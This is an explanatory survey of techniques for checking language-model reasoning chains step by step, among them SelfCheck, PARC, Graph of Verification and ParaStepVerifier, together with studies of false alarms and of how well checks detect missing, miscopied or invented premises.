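The gains are clearest on word puzzles. They are smaller in mathematics, where a simpler method, writing six solutions and picking the best, sometimes did better. GPT-4o-mini scored 18.0% on AIME and 81.5% on MATH with that method.

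These scores reflect the whole system, including its branching and its instructions for particular kinds of problem. To isolate the checker's effect, the researchers switched it off, and scores fell on most tasks. They conclude that the checker can identify certain errors as intended. That is plausible, but switching off the checker removes both the list of error types and an extra look at the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether listing the types helps the model find more errors.

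The samples are also small. For a score near 60% on 100 questions, the standard error is about five percentage points. Running the same questions three times reduces the variation between runs but doesn't make the questions more representative. The paper shows the results without the checker only in a chart, and a drop of a few points on one benchmark would be weak evidence by itself.

The most important limitation is that the evaluation measures only final answers, so it gives no detection rate for any of the thirteen error types and no false-alarm rate. The checker might catch most calculation errors and almost no unit errors, or the reverse, and the scores would look the same. Measuring detection by type would require solutions with known errors of each type, which the benchmark PRMBench provides for mathematics.

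## Is it better to check the whole chain or one step at a time?

Checking one step at a time usually finds more errors than reading the whole chain once, especially when the chain is long. It also takes several times as much computation and leads many models to reject more correct chains. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice along two dimensions: how large a unit the model checks at once, and how much of the earlier text it sees.

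The last step of the tank chain is "10% of 60 is 6, and 60 − 6 = 54". The unit being checked could be that subtraction, the whole step, or all three steps together. The context could be everything before the step, or only its two premises, the 60 litres and the 10% loss. A short context contains less to distract the checker, but a model usually has to select it and may leave out something that matters.

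### SelfCheck: redo the step and compare

SelfCheck, from 2023, was an early attempt to check single steps without training a special model. The obvious method, asking GPT-3.5 to verify whole solutions, had already failed. The model accepted 98% of solutions, right or wrong, on GSM8K and 100% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Miao and colleagues found that asking directly about each step was only slightly better, and they suggest three reasons. The model has to understand the step, find what it relies on and judge it, all at once. Its training text probably contains little checking compared with ordinary problem solving. And a model that made a mistake when writing a step is likely to make the same mistake when judging it. They therefore had the model redo each step, using four separate prompts:

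1. **Extract the target.** The model reads the question and the chain so far, and describes in one sentence what the step does.
2. **Collect the information.** It picks out the sentences in the question and the earlier steps that the step directly follows from.
3. **Regenerate the step.** It tries to reach the target from the collected information, without seeing the original step.
4. **Compare.** It reads both versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or isn't directly related to it.

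In the paper's example, a solution to a problem about a circle's area correctly reaches the circle's equation, 6*x* = *x*² + *y*². The next step completes the square incorrectly and gets a radius of 3/2. SelfCheck extracts the step's target (complete the square) and the one relevant earlier step, then regenerates the step from them. The new version gives a radius of 3, so SelfCheck reports a contradiction when it compares the two. The area should be 9π, not the original solution's 9π/4.

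The results for all steps feed into a confidence score between 0 and 1. With *C* contradictions and *U* "not directly related" results, the score is

*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(*C* + 0.3*U*)).

A solution with no failed checks scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24, while one unrelated result lowers it only to 0.85. Miao and colleagues chose this gradual penalty because the checks are sometimes wrong.

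The SelfCheck paper also compares its method with simpler versions, using GPT-3.5 and 100 questions from MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics set. Accuracy here is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the model does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judges the whole solution | 55.0% |
| Judges each step, seeing the question and all earlier steps | 57.2% |
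| Judges each step, seeing only the collected information | 63.1% |
| The same, with a worked example in the prompt | 64.2% |
| Regenerates each step and compares (SelfCheck) | 66.7% |

Splitting the solution into steps added only 2.2 percentage points. Narrowing the context added another 5.9 points, but the narrower prompt also named three kinds of error to look for, which may explain part of the gain. Regeneration scored 2.5 points higher than the best direct check, a small difference on 100 questions.

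The scores were more useful for choosing between answers. When GPT-3.5 wrote two solutions to each MathQA question, weighting them by SelfCheck's scores raised accuracy from 59.2% to 64.6%. The benefit was smaller where the model was already strong. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, going from 87.1% to 86.9%.

### PARC: judge each step against its premises

Premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC), from 2025, keep SelfCheck's narrow context but go back to judging the original step. A model first lists the earlier steps that each step relies on. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking separately, for every pair of steps, whether one relied on the other. This took many more queries, and it was less accurate because the models often mistook a premise of a premise for a direct one.

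The model checks each step for native errors using two prompts. With one, it sees only the step and looks for mathematical errors. With the other, it also sees the premises and checks whether the step is logically consistent with them. The program described earlier then marks the accumulated errors.

To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve mathematics problems from GSM8K, MATH, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. From each dataset they took 50 solutions with right answers and 50 with wrong ones, then had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions to create a third group. o1-preview supplied the reference labels for premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premise labels in four and with the error labels in five, so differences of a point or two mean little.

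The table shows how accurately four of the seven models labelled steps, first when given all the earlier steps and then when given only the premises that the same model had extracted.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% → 64.5% | 60.2% → 54.9% | 55.1% → 59.2% | 59.5% → 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% → 81.9% | 69.8% → 75.5% | 63.5% → 72.5% | 69.5% → 76.5% |
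| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1% → 80.6% | 67.5% → 77.3% | 62.5% → 74.4% | 62.2% → 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% → 79.8% | 66.5% → 76.5% | 68.6% → 73.0% | 69.4% → 79.4% |

The improvement is 6 to 16 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but the full results range from a loss of 5.3 points for the smallest Llama model on MATH to a gain of 17.5 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K.

Much of the gain comes from accumulated errors. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 44.9% on accumulated errors, but only from 48.2% to 55.1% on native errors. The program labels accumulated errors automatically once the links exist, so PARC improves the search for the original mistake less than the averages suggest. The gain also can't all be credited to the narrower context, because the comparison method used a single prompt to choose among all the labels, while PARC splits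 the work between several.

The models also mistakenly flagged more correct steps as errors when they saw only the premises. In entirely correct MATH solutions, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 96.2% of steps correctly with the full context and 77.9% with only the premises. GPT-4o labelled 98.6% correctly with the full context and 91.8% with only the premises.

### Graph of Verification: check steps in order of dependence

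Graph of Verification treats a solution as a dependency graph. Each statement is a node, and an arrow runs from each premise to the statements that rely on it. The arrows can't form a loop, because a statement in a loop would help to justify itself. A topological order is any order that puts each statement after all its premises. In the tank problem, the 180 litres must come after the flow rate and the time, but the 10% loss can come anywhere before the last step.

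The model checks the statements in that order, either one at a time, as atomic nodes, or in blocks of several consecutive statements, such as paragraphs. If the whole solution is one block, this is an ordinary whole-chain check.

A step holds only if all its premises hold and the inference from them passes:

*T*(step) = [*T*(premise) is true for every premise] and Verify(step, context).

The context must include the premises and can also include other text that has already passed the check. Under this rule, accumulated errors therefore also count as false. In practice, the model never reaches them because checking stops at the first failure.

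Fang and colleagues first tested the method on number triangles. A triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and adding each pair of neighbours gives the next row, until one number is left. A triangle with eight starting numbers takes 28 additions. The researchers generated 500 triangles of each size and gave each a 50% chance of containing one sum with a wrong digit. They scored the models by the harmonic mean described earlier, and counted a faulty triangle as a success only if the model located the first error.

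Qwen 2.5 72B scored 99.6% with two starting numbers but 49.5% with eight when it checked the whole triangle. It scored 98.1% with eight when it checked each addition separately. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, improved from 51.5% to 70.7%. The whole-triangle prompt had also included an instruction to examine each equation, and the models' written checks looked as though they had followed it.

This is strong evidence that these models struggle to check a long list of sums at once, but it barely tests the graph. The prompt for each check contained only one addition, so if a solution had copied a number wrongly from one row to the next, the triangle would still pass as long as every addition was correct. The experiment never tested this because all the planted errors were wrong sums, which a calculator would have caught.

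The second experiment used solutions from ProcessBench, where the reasoning is in ordinary prose. The models checked one paragraph at a time, given the question and all earlier paragraphs. The table gives some results, with the whole-solution figure first.

| Model and problem set | Correct solutions passed | First errors located | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 66.3% → 89.1% | 36.7% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 58.0% |
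| Qwen 2.5 72B, GSM8K | 98.4% → 98.9% | 61.4% → 67.6% | 75.6% → 80.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | 96.9% → 92.2% | 66.2% → 68.6% | 78.6% → 78.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, OlympiadBench | 90.0% → 79.9% | 22.4% → 55.0% | 35.9% → 65.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, OlympiadBench | 88.5% → 84.0% | 33.7% → 49.4% | 48.9% → 62.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, OlympiadBench | 90.0% → 64.6% | 30.9% → 57.0% | 46.0% → 60.5% |

All six models located more errors on all three problem sets when they checked solutions one paragraph at a time instead of whole. But in 10 of these 18 comparisons, they also wrongly flagged more correct solutions. The increase was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, where the share of correct solutions it flagged rose from 10% to 35%. The whole-solution scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences in setup could account for some of the gaps.

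In one GSM8K problem, checking a paragraph separately exposed an error that the model missed when checking the whole solution. Mario has six sled dogs, each with four legs, and a pair of snowshoes costs $12. The solution counts 24 legs and calculates the price of 24 pairs, $288, as if each leg needed its own pair. When the model checked the whole solution, it marked every paragraph correct. When it checked the paragraph with the error separately, it identified that a pair covers two legs, so Mario needs only 12 pairs.

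The prompt presents the earlier paragraphs to the model as correct. This keeps the model focused on the current paragraph, but if it misses an error early on, it treats that error as correct in every later check. Checking by paragraph also cost 3.6 times as much as checking the whole solution at once on GSM8K, and checking each sum in the triangles cost 9.5 times as much.

### ParaStepVerifier: one error fails the solution

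ParaStepVerifier combines step checks with a list of error types. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, express its rule as a product. For each step and each error type *j*, let *e*ⱼ be 1 if the step contains that error and 0 if it doesn't. With *m* error types, the verdict on the step is

*V* = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₘ).

*V* is 1 only if the checker finds none of the errors, because a single *e*ⱼ = 1 makes the product 0. The solution's verdict is the product of all the step verdicts, so the checker rejects the whole solution if it finds an error in any step.

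The prompt lists five types of error: guessing from examples, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and logical fallacies. The list leaves out calculation errors because a program can often handle those. The prompt is less tidy than the formula, because it covers all five types at once and ends by telling the model to reject a step for any calculation error or logical flaw. The model also sees later steps, which it may use to understand where the solution is going but not to justify the step it is checking.

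Atomic Reasoner's evaluation couldn't separate the benefit of a list of error types from the benefit of an extra check. Guo and colleagues come closer to separating them, because they tested whole-solution and step checks both with and without the list. They used solutions to 204 competition problems by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 that mathematics graduate students had judged. Scores are F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions that the checker flags and the share of its flags that are right.

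| Checker | Whole solution, no list | Steps, no list | Whole solution, with list | Steps, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 57.6% | 66.7% | 74.3% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 68.6% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 71.6% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |

For three of the four models, adding the list to a whole-solution check helped more than splitting the solution into steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained almost nothing from the split once it had the list. But the list closely matches the categories the human annotators used, and guessing was the main fault in about a third of the flawed solutions. Many of those solutions reach the right answer by trying a few cases and assuming the pattern continues. A model without the list might accept these solutions, so some of the improvement probably comes from telling the model how strict to be.

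These scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. The published scores on the 62 International Mathematical Olympiad problems are all consistent with every solution being wrong, in which case a checker that flagged every solution would score 100%.

A stronger model can also make splitting solutions into steps unnecessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3% when it checked whole solutions without the list, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash with the full step-by-step method. But Flash cost $0.97 for the whole test, compared with $9.32 for Pro.

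### How false alarms compound

If a checker rejects a chain after one flagged step, it is more likely to reject a correct chain the longer the chain is. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and each check is independent, a correct 20-step chain passes only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and a correct 50-step chain about 36% of the time. To pass 95% of correct 20-step chains, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step. Real rates can be far higher. In Mittal and Arike's test of single steps, o4-mini flagged 10.4% of the correct ones. At that rate, only about 11% of correct 20-step chains would pass.

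Separate checks for each error type would add to the false alarms. Five checks on each of 20 steps give 100 chances of a false alarm, and if each chance is 2%, only 13% of correct chains would pass. ParaStepVerifier avoids this by checking for all its error types in one prompt.

False alarms aren't independent. A model that gets a convention wrong may flag every step that uses it, so the alarms fall on fewer chains. If they clustered completely, 98% of correct chains would pass instead of 67%. Most checkers probably fall between those two rates.

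Repeating a check has a similar effect. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that runs its check several times and rejects a proof if any run reports an error. Extra runs can only add flags, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can rise but not fall.

A checker can also combine whole-chain and step checks. The method in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reads the whole proof, then checks each half, then smaller parts, and rejects the proof as soon as it flags an error. Rejecting a proof with obvious errors therefore takes little compute. The method was the most efficient and highest-scoring of those compared in the paper, but it doesn't solve the false-alarm problem, because one mistaken flag is still enough to reject a correct proof.

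One remedy is to make the checker confirm each flaw before reporting it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checker that does this. It found the fatal error in all 10 invalid proofs but also rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones. One of those three divided by a value that the stated conditions allowed to be zero. The human expert had assumed, by convention, that the value was positive.

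Some of these disputes are about standards of proof more than errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) divides false alarms on valid proofs into two types. In one, the checker interprets an object or convention differently from the proof. In the other, it is too strict, for instance when it flags a proof for leaving out a routine derivation. Having the checker confirm a flag won't help much if it applies the same strict standard the second time.

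### How much earlier text helps?

The methods above differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of context. You, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*. GPT-4o-mini judged each step given the starting facts alone, those facts plus all earlier steps, or those facts plus only the earlier steps that had passed. It also judged every step of the chain in one prompt.

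The paper's method for the third condition, ARES, doesn't have to fully accept or reject a doubtful step. If the model gives a step a 70% chance of following, ARES keeps it as a premise in about 70% of repeated runs, then averages the results for later steps. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over correct and incorrect steps.

| What the model sees | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees |
|---|---|---|---|
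| Whole chain, all steps judged together | 64.3% | 38.1% | 62.8% |
| Starting facts only | 48.4% | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| Starting facts and all earlier steps | 59.6% | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| Starting facts and earlier steps that passed (ARES) | 64.0% | 70.8% | 90.3% |

On PRMBench, a set of mathematics solutions with altered steps, reading the whole chain worked as well as any other method. On DeltaBench, which has much longer chains, it was the worst method by far. Withholding the earlier steps made results worse on both benchmarks, because many steps are very hard to verify from the starting facts alone.

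The results on ClaimTrees, a set of artificial logic problems, need more careful interpretation. In one example, a step derives the symbol SG from a rule that doesn't exist. The next step correctly applies a real rule that turns SG into C6. A model that sees all the earlier steps accepts the second step because SG appears in them. ARES removes the unsupported SG and rejects both steps.

The test labels that second step as wrong, so ARES scores higher for finding accumulated errors. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer needs just the first flag. On DeltaBench, where accumulated errors are less common and the labels don't always include them, removing doubtful steps raised the score by less than a point compared with keeping every step. Removing steps is also risky, because if the checker wrongly rejects a correct step, later steps lose a premise they need.

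### When a model selects the wrong premises

SelfCheck and PARC both depend on a model to choose what the checker sees. The earlier tank chain wrongly subtracted the 10% first and got 216. If the model selects only the facts that the tank holds 240 litres and loses 10%, that step looks correct. The checker cannot detect the mistake without the omitted words "of what is left".

Another problem with SelfCheck is that it takes the target from the step it is testing. In this chain, the target would be something like "subtract 10% of the tank's initial volume". A model following this instruction will get 216 again, so the comparison will support the faulty step. Regeneration is well suited to catching mistakes in how a step is carried out, but it is much weaker when the step sets out to do the wrong thing, which was the more common failure in Hegde's experiments.

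In the PARC experiments, GPT-4o found 94.4% of the reference premises on GSM8K and 89.8% on MATH. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% on both, but GPT-4o-mini found only 69.3% on MATH. If a model had a 94.4% chance of finding each premise, independent of the others, it would find all ten premises in a chain only about 56% of the time.

Even so, these omissions had little effect on accuracy in that study. When Mukherjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's premises with the reference premises, its accuracy at labelling errors fell by 1.1 points on GSM8K and rose by 0.3 on MATH, 2.6 on Orca-Math and 3.5 on MetaMathQA. But the reference premises also came from a model, and they include only earlier steps, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model leaves out a condition stated in the question, which is the kind of omission that hides the error in the tank chain.

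Missing premises don't fully explain the extra false alarms either. On MATH, Qwen 2.5 7B found only 59.7% of the premises but correctly labelled 82.7% of the steps in correct solutions. Llama 3.1 8B found 82.4% of the premises but correctly labelled only 51.0% of those steps. Some models seem more likely to label a step wrong when it appears with little context.

When the reasoning is in ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues show the checker all the earlier paragraphs instead of selecting some of them. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 75.2% this way, compared with 66.5% using PARC and 60.7% when it read the whole solution at once. They attribute PARC's lower score to fragile premise extraction. That is plausible, but they took PARC's figures from a public reply by its creators instead of running it themselves, so the prompts may also differ.

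Even a good checker can't work properly if it is given the wrong material. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its own test cases but then received wrong subproblems from the model it was checking. In another failure, the verifier never received the final answer it should have checked. Formal tools don't remove this problem, because a model usually has to translate the reasoning for them. *SymStep* (2026) translates one step at a time to make the translation less fragile.

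Ordinary code can do some of the checking. Bąba (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted structural defects, including loops, in graphs that represent arguments. A language model found nearly all of them but also objected to almost one in ten correct graphs, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same graph. A program can test for loops exactly and much faster. It can't detect a missing arrow from a needed premise, though, because the graph can be well formed without it. For reasoning in ordinary prose, the safer default is therefore to check one paragraph at a time with the full question and all earlier text in view, and to narrow the context only where the premises are explicit.

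## How well do checks catch misread and missing premises?

Checks find invented premises much more reliably than missing ones, although defining omissions in the prompt narrows the gap. There is less direct evidence about premises copied incorrectly into a reasoning chain.

In the tank problem, a miscopied number, such as 420 litres instead of 240, or an invented leak would appear in the chain, so a checker could compare it with the question. If the chain leaves out the 10% loss, the checker has to work out what a solution needs and notice that the loss is missing.

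Catching a missing premise takes more judgement than catching a misread one, because every good chain of reasoning leaves something out. For example, a correct solution to a problem about a water tank may not mention that nobody refills the tank, and few people would call that an error. A checker therefore has to decide which omissions matter, both for facts from the question and for parts of a formula, such as an inverse-square factor.

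### People and models checking the same chains

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025, updated 2026), Park, Deng and colleagues compared how well people and models find planted errors in moral reasoning. They used 400 scenarios, each an image with a short description of a social situation. For each scenario, GPT-4V wrote two step-by-step reasoning chains about whether the behaviour was acceptable, one reaching the benchmark's verdict and one reaching the opposite verdict, for a total of 800 chains.

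The researchers left some chains clean and planted one error in each of the others:

- For an omission, they removed a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supported.

A hallucination here is an invented premise. None of the three is exactly a miscopied premise, although a contradiction is similar in that both produce two statements that disagree.

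Each of 800 people read one reasoning chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, checked the same material: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Planted error | People who reported an error | Detection rates of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
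| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean chains, so an omission raised the rate by only 24 percentage points. Omissions were the hardest type of error for every model too.

Whether people reported an error depended partly on whether the verdict matched the benchmark's label. When it did, they flagged 4% of clean chains and 31% of chains with omissions. When it didn't, they flagged 27% and 48%. False alarms rose more than detections, so the higher detection rate is not a sign of closer reading. Confident wording lowered the share of chains that people flagged from 47.0% to 40.5%. People missed the error and still reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with an omission, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations.

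Some of the missed omissions may not have looked like errors. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of a sample of altered chains, but they could consult the definitions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found some missing steps too obvious to state.

Repeating a check helps less than it would if the runs were independent. In a separate test with 50 chains for each kind of error, the researchers ran a model's check five times on each chain. It identified contradictions in 100% of the runs, hallucinations in 95.6% and omissions in 28.4%. If every run had an independent 28.4% chance of finding an omission, five runs would find about 81% of the omissions at least once, but they found only 42%. The researchers call omission detection unstable, but on most of these chains the model consistently missed the omission in all five runs.

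### Does it help to define omissions in the prompt?

Park and colleagues also tried three prompts on chains whose errors they knew. The generic prompt asks only whether the reasoning contains a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defines omissions, contradictions and hallucinations, and asks which, if any, are present. The omission-targeted prompt adds an instruction to check for a missing premise that the verdict needs.

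| Prompt | Clean chains flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that naming error types helps a checker. Atomic Reasoner's evaluation measured only final answers, and ParaStepVerifier's list may have worked partly by setting how strict the model should be. Here the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%, so extra strictness doesn't explain the gain. The definitions cut the share of missed contradictions from 25% to 2%, and of missed hallucinations from 18% to 1%. The researchers understate this result when they describe detection of both as largely insensitive to the prompt.

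The omission-targeted prompt is a much worse bargain. Imagine 1,000 chains, 100 of them with an omission and the rest clean:

| Prompt | Omissions found | False alarms | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31 | 180 | 15% |
| Taxonomy | 79 | 180 | 31% |
| Omission-targeted | 90 | 450 | 17% |

A model told to look for something missing can nearly always find something. With that instruction, it finds 11 more omissions than with the taxonomy prompt, but it also raises 270 more false alarms.

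The definitions probably help less in ordinary use, because the researchers planted errors from the same three-item list that the taxonomy prompt defines. A real chain might contain a type of error that isn't on the list. A model judge also screened the altered chains against the list, and the researchers regenerated any chain in which it didn't find the intended error, so omissions that the judge couldn't detect were less likely to reach the test. In a test on logical fallacies, definitions made no difference.

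The paper is inconsistent about which prompt produced the main detection rates for the six models. The results section describes the taxonomy prompt as the one "used for our analysis", but the limitations section and an appendix state that the models received the generic question, to match what people answered. The appendix suggests that the researchers used the generic prompt to measure detection and the taxonomy prompt to label errors elsewhere in the study, which would explain the inconsistency.

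The numbers mostly support that explanation. The models' range for omissions, 30–68%, starts close to the generic prompt's 31% and lies entirely below the taxonomy prompt's 79%. Their best rates for contradictions and hallucinations are also below the taxonomy prompt's. The repeated runs fit the explanation less well, because their 28.4% for omissions is close to the generic prompt's rate while their near-perfect rates for the other errors resemble the taxonomy prompt's. The main rates therefore probably show what models find when they aren't told what to look for. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between prompts, which reports each prompt's results separately.

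Park and colleagues argue that omissions are also the most common error in models' own reasoning, occurring in 56–68% of the chains they examined, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In a smaller test, the taxonomy-based judge found errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains, which is hard to reconcile with omissions in more than half of them. The 56–68% may be a share of errors rather than chains. Even if every chain were sound, a judge that flags 20% of clean chains would produce most of the 23%.

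### Locating a misreading

A misreading may not become visible until a later step. Suppose a model misreads the tank's 45 minutes as 45 hours. It correctly calculates from that figure that 10,800 litres drain out, then subtracts 10,800 from 240. This gives an impossible negative volume, so a checker may flag the subtraction instead of the step with the misreading.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics solutions that it treats as student work. Six models had to name the first wrong step in incorrect solutions from two collections. One contains 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems, labeled with the first wrong step and the type of mistake. The other contains 2,077 solutions to harder problems.

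The models located the error in 43–55% of the grade-school solutions and 20–43% of the harder ones when given only the problem and the wrong solution. Random guessing scored 18% and 10%. Even when the models also saw a correct reference solution, the best scores were 64% and 50%. The reference shows which facts are needed and how to use them, so missing knowledge can't be the whole problem. The reference may use a different method or different steps, which is part of the difficulty. When a model first rewrote the reference to follow the student's approach, Llama 3 70B's score on the grade-school set rose from 50% to 61%, but the strongest models gained little.

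For the grade-school set, Srivatsa and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the step containing the error, as a fraction of the solution's length. For misunderstandings of the question, models guessed a step that was much too late. For calculation and unit-conversion errors, the guesses were not consistently early or late. For missing or extra variables, they tended to be slightly too early.

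This result measures only how far off the models' guesses were, pooled over all models and prompts, so it doesn't show how often they caught each type. Part of the delay could also arise because misreadings probably tend to come near the start of a solution, which leaves more room for a wrong guess after them than before them. Whatever its cause, the delay matters for repair, because a model that starts again from the step where the trouble became visible will keep the misreading.

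### Repairing a wrong premise

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) reports results by error type for a system that detects errors and then tries to fix them. GPT-4 solves the problem five more times and compares the answers, rates its confidence in each step, and checks whether each step follows from the one before. The system combines these signals into an error score, picks one of three error types, and gives GPT-4 a repair instruction for that type.

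The test set has 440 tasks, 80 of them clean and 120 for each of the three error types. The system corrected 78.3% of the arithmetic errors, 65.0% of the logic gaps and 54.2% of the premise errors. At this sample size, the difference between arithmetic and premise errors is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between logic gaps and premise errors could be due to chance.

These are repair rates, so they don't show whether the system overlooked the premise errors or noticed them and failed to fix them. There is some reason to suspect it overlooked them. If all five new solutions make the same false assumption, they will agree with each other. Checking whether each step follows from the last won't catch the assumption either, because a valid step can follow from a false premise.

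The tasks also limit what the result shows about misreadings. GPT-4 generated them from templates, so the errors are the kind GPT-4 produces on request, although two people checked the labels. In the paper's example of a premise error, a chain of reasoning includes the assumption that water always boils at 100°C, ignoring altitude. This is a false belief about the world, so rereading the question wouldn't expose it.

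### When the question itself is flawed

A checker that compares a chain of reasoning with the question assumes that the question is sound. If the question contradicts itself or lacks a necessary number, the chain can copy it exactly and still have no good basis for an answer. Models often fail to point out these problems unless prompted to look for them.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, gave 15 models 1,200 flawed mathematics problems. In one, half of a library's 50 books are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. Other problems include a faulty partial solution, so the results don't measure premise checking alone. The models reported the flaw in 4.0–40.5% of cases without a prompt to check and in 53.5–77.9% with one. o4-mini rose from 4.0%, the lowest unprompted rate, to 74.2% with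 the prompt, so it could recognise most of the flaws but rarely mentioned them unprompted. The researchers didn't test the same prompt on sound problems, so the results include no false-alarm rate.

Some models notice a missing premise while reasoning but answer anyway. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. GPT-4o identified the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the number, in 46.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, did so in only 16.5%. Yet in 95.5% of its chains, it expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, on average by the second step.

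That contrast probably overstates how well DeepSeek-R1 detects gaps. Models like it also write "wait" and "maybe" when they solve sound problems, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often suspicion appears in the reasoning for those. Still, a checker that reads the whole chain could use such doubts as evidence of a gap, even when the final answer omits them.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores how a model responds to a gap in the information a problem gives. Silently making up the missing information scores 0, stating an assumption scores 25, refusing to answer scores 50, answering in terms of an unknown quantity scores 75, and asking for the missing information scores 100. GPT-5 averaged about 20 on 274 problems, the highest of the existing models compared. At most about 40% of its responses can have scored 50 or more, and the share is lower if any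 of those scored above 50 or any of the others scored 25. The scores by type of gap are unusable because all six of GPT-5's are below 12, so they can't average 20.

Training seems to contribute to the problem. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on solvable problems and rewarded only correct answers, its score fell from 22.8 to 8.7. The starting model had already been trained on examples of missing premises, so part of the fall comes from losing what it had learned from them. Rewarding the model for asking for clarification, giving a conditional answer or declining raised the score to 51.7, though its accuracy on GSM8K was about two points lower than the answer-only version's. Prompting the model to express its uncertainty gave a score of only 9.6.

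### Gaps, contradictions and false alarms

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test that includes sound questions for comparison. It tested 16 models on turning ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Half of the 3,600 questions came from existing benchmarks, and the other half were flawed versions of them. The models received each question under three different instructions.

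| Instruction | Flawed questions detected | Original questions not accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 31.9% | Not measured |
| The question may contain errors, so assess it first | 67.2% | 17.4% |
| The question is flawed, so explain the problem | 93.1% | 67.9% |

With the milder warning, the models detected 92–97% of contradictions, but only 59–76% of missing premises and 19–24% of ambiguous or unclear requests. The moral-reasoning study found a similar pattern, though its flaws were in reasoning chains rather than questions.

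When a model doesn't notice that a question is missing information, it usually fills the gap itself. Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found that in 72.6% the model had supplied an unsupported interpretation or value. For example, when a question asks about the "person with id 5" and the database has no table of people, the model silently assumes that the person is an actor. A later checking pass might have an easier job than the original model, because it can look for values and assumptions in the reasoning that the question doesn't contain.

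Invented premises are harder to catch when they are already in the question. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that gaps trigger checks, but that models adopt an unsupported premise if they can use it to reach an answer. They don't adopt the same sort of premise when it is equally coherent but useless in the calculation. A missing number can stop a model that is trying to solve a problem, whereas an invented one lets it continue. This is compatible with the finding that omissions are hardest to catch, which concerns models checking a finished chain. The chain already contains an answer, so a gap no longer stops the model.

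Newer models are better at noticing flaws unprompted, but they are still unreliable. In the database test, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed flaws without a warning most often, at a rate of 49.2%, compared with 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 41.7%, compared with 26.1% for GPT-5.4. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on requests for recommendations, found an average detection rate of about 52% across 11 models. Once a model had detected a flaw, it could usually locate it.

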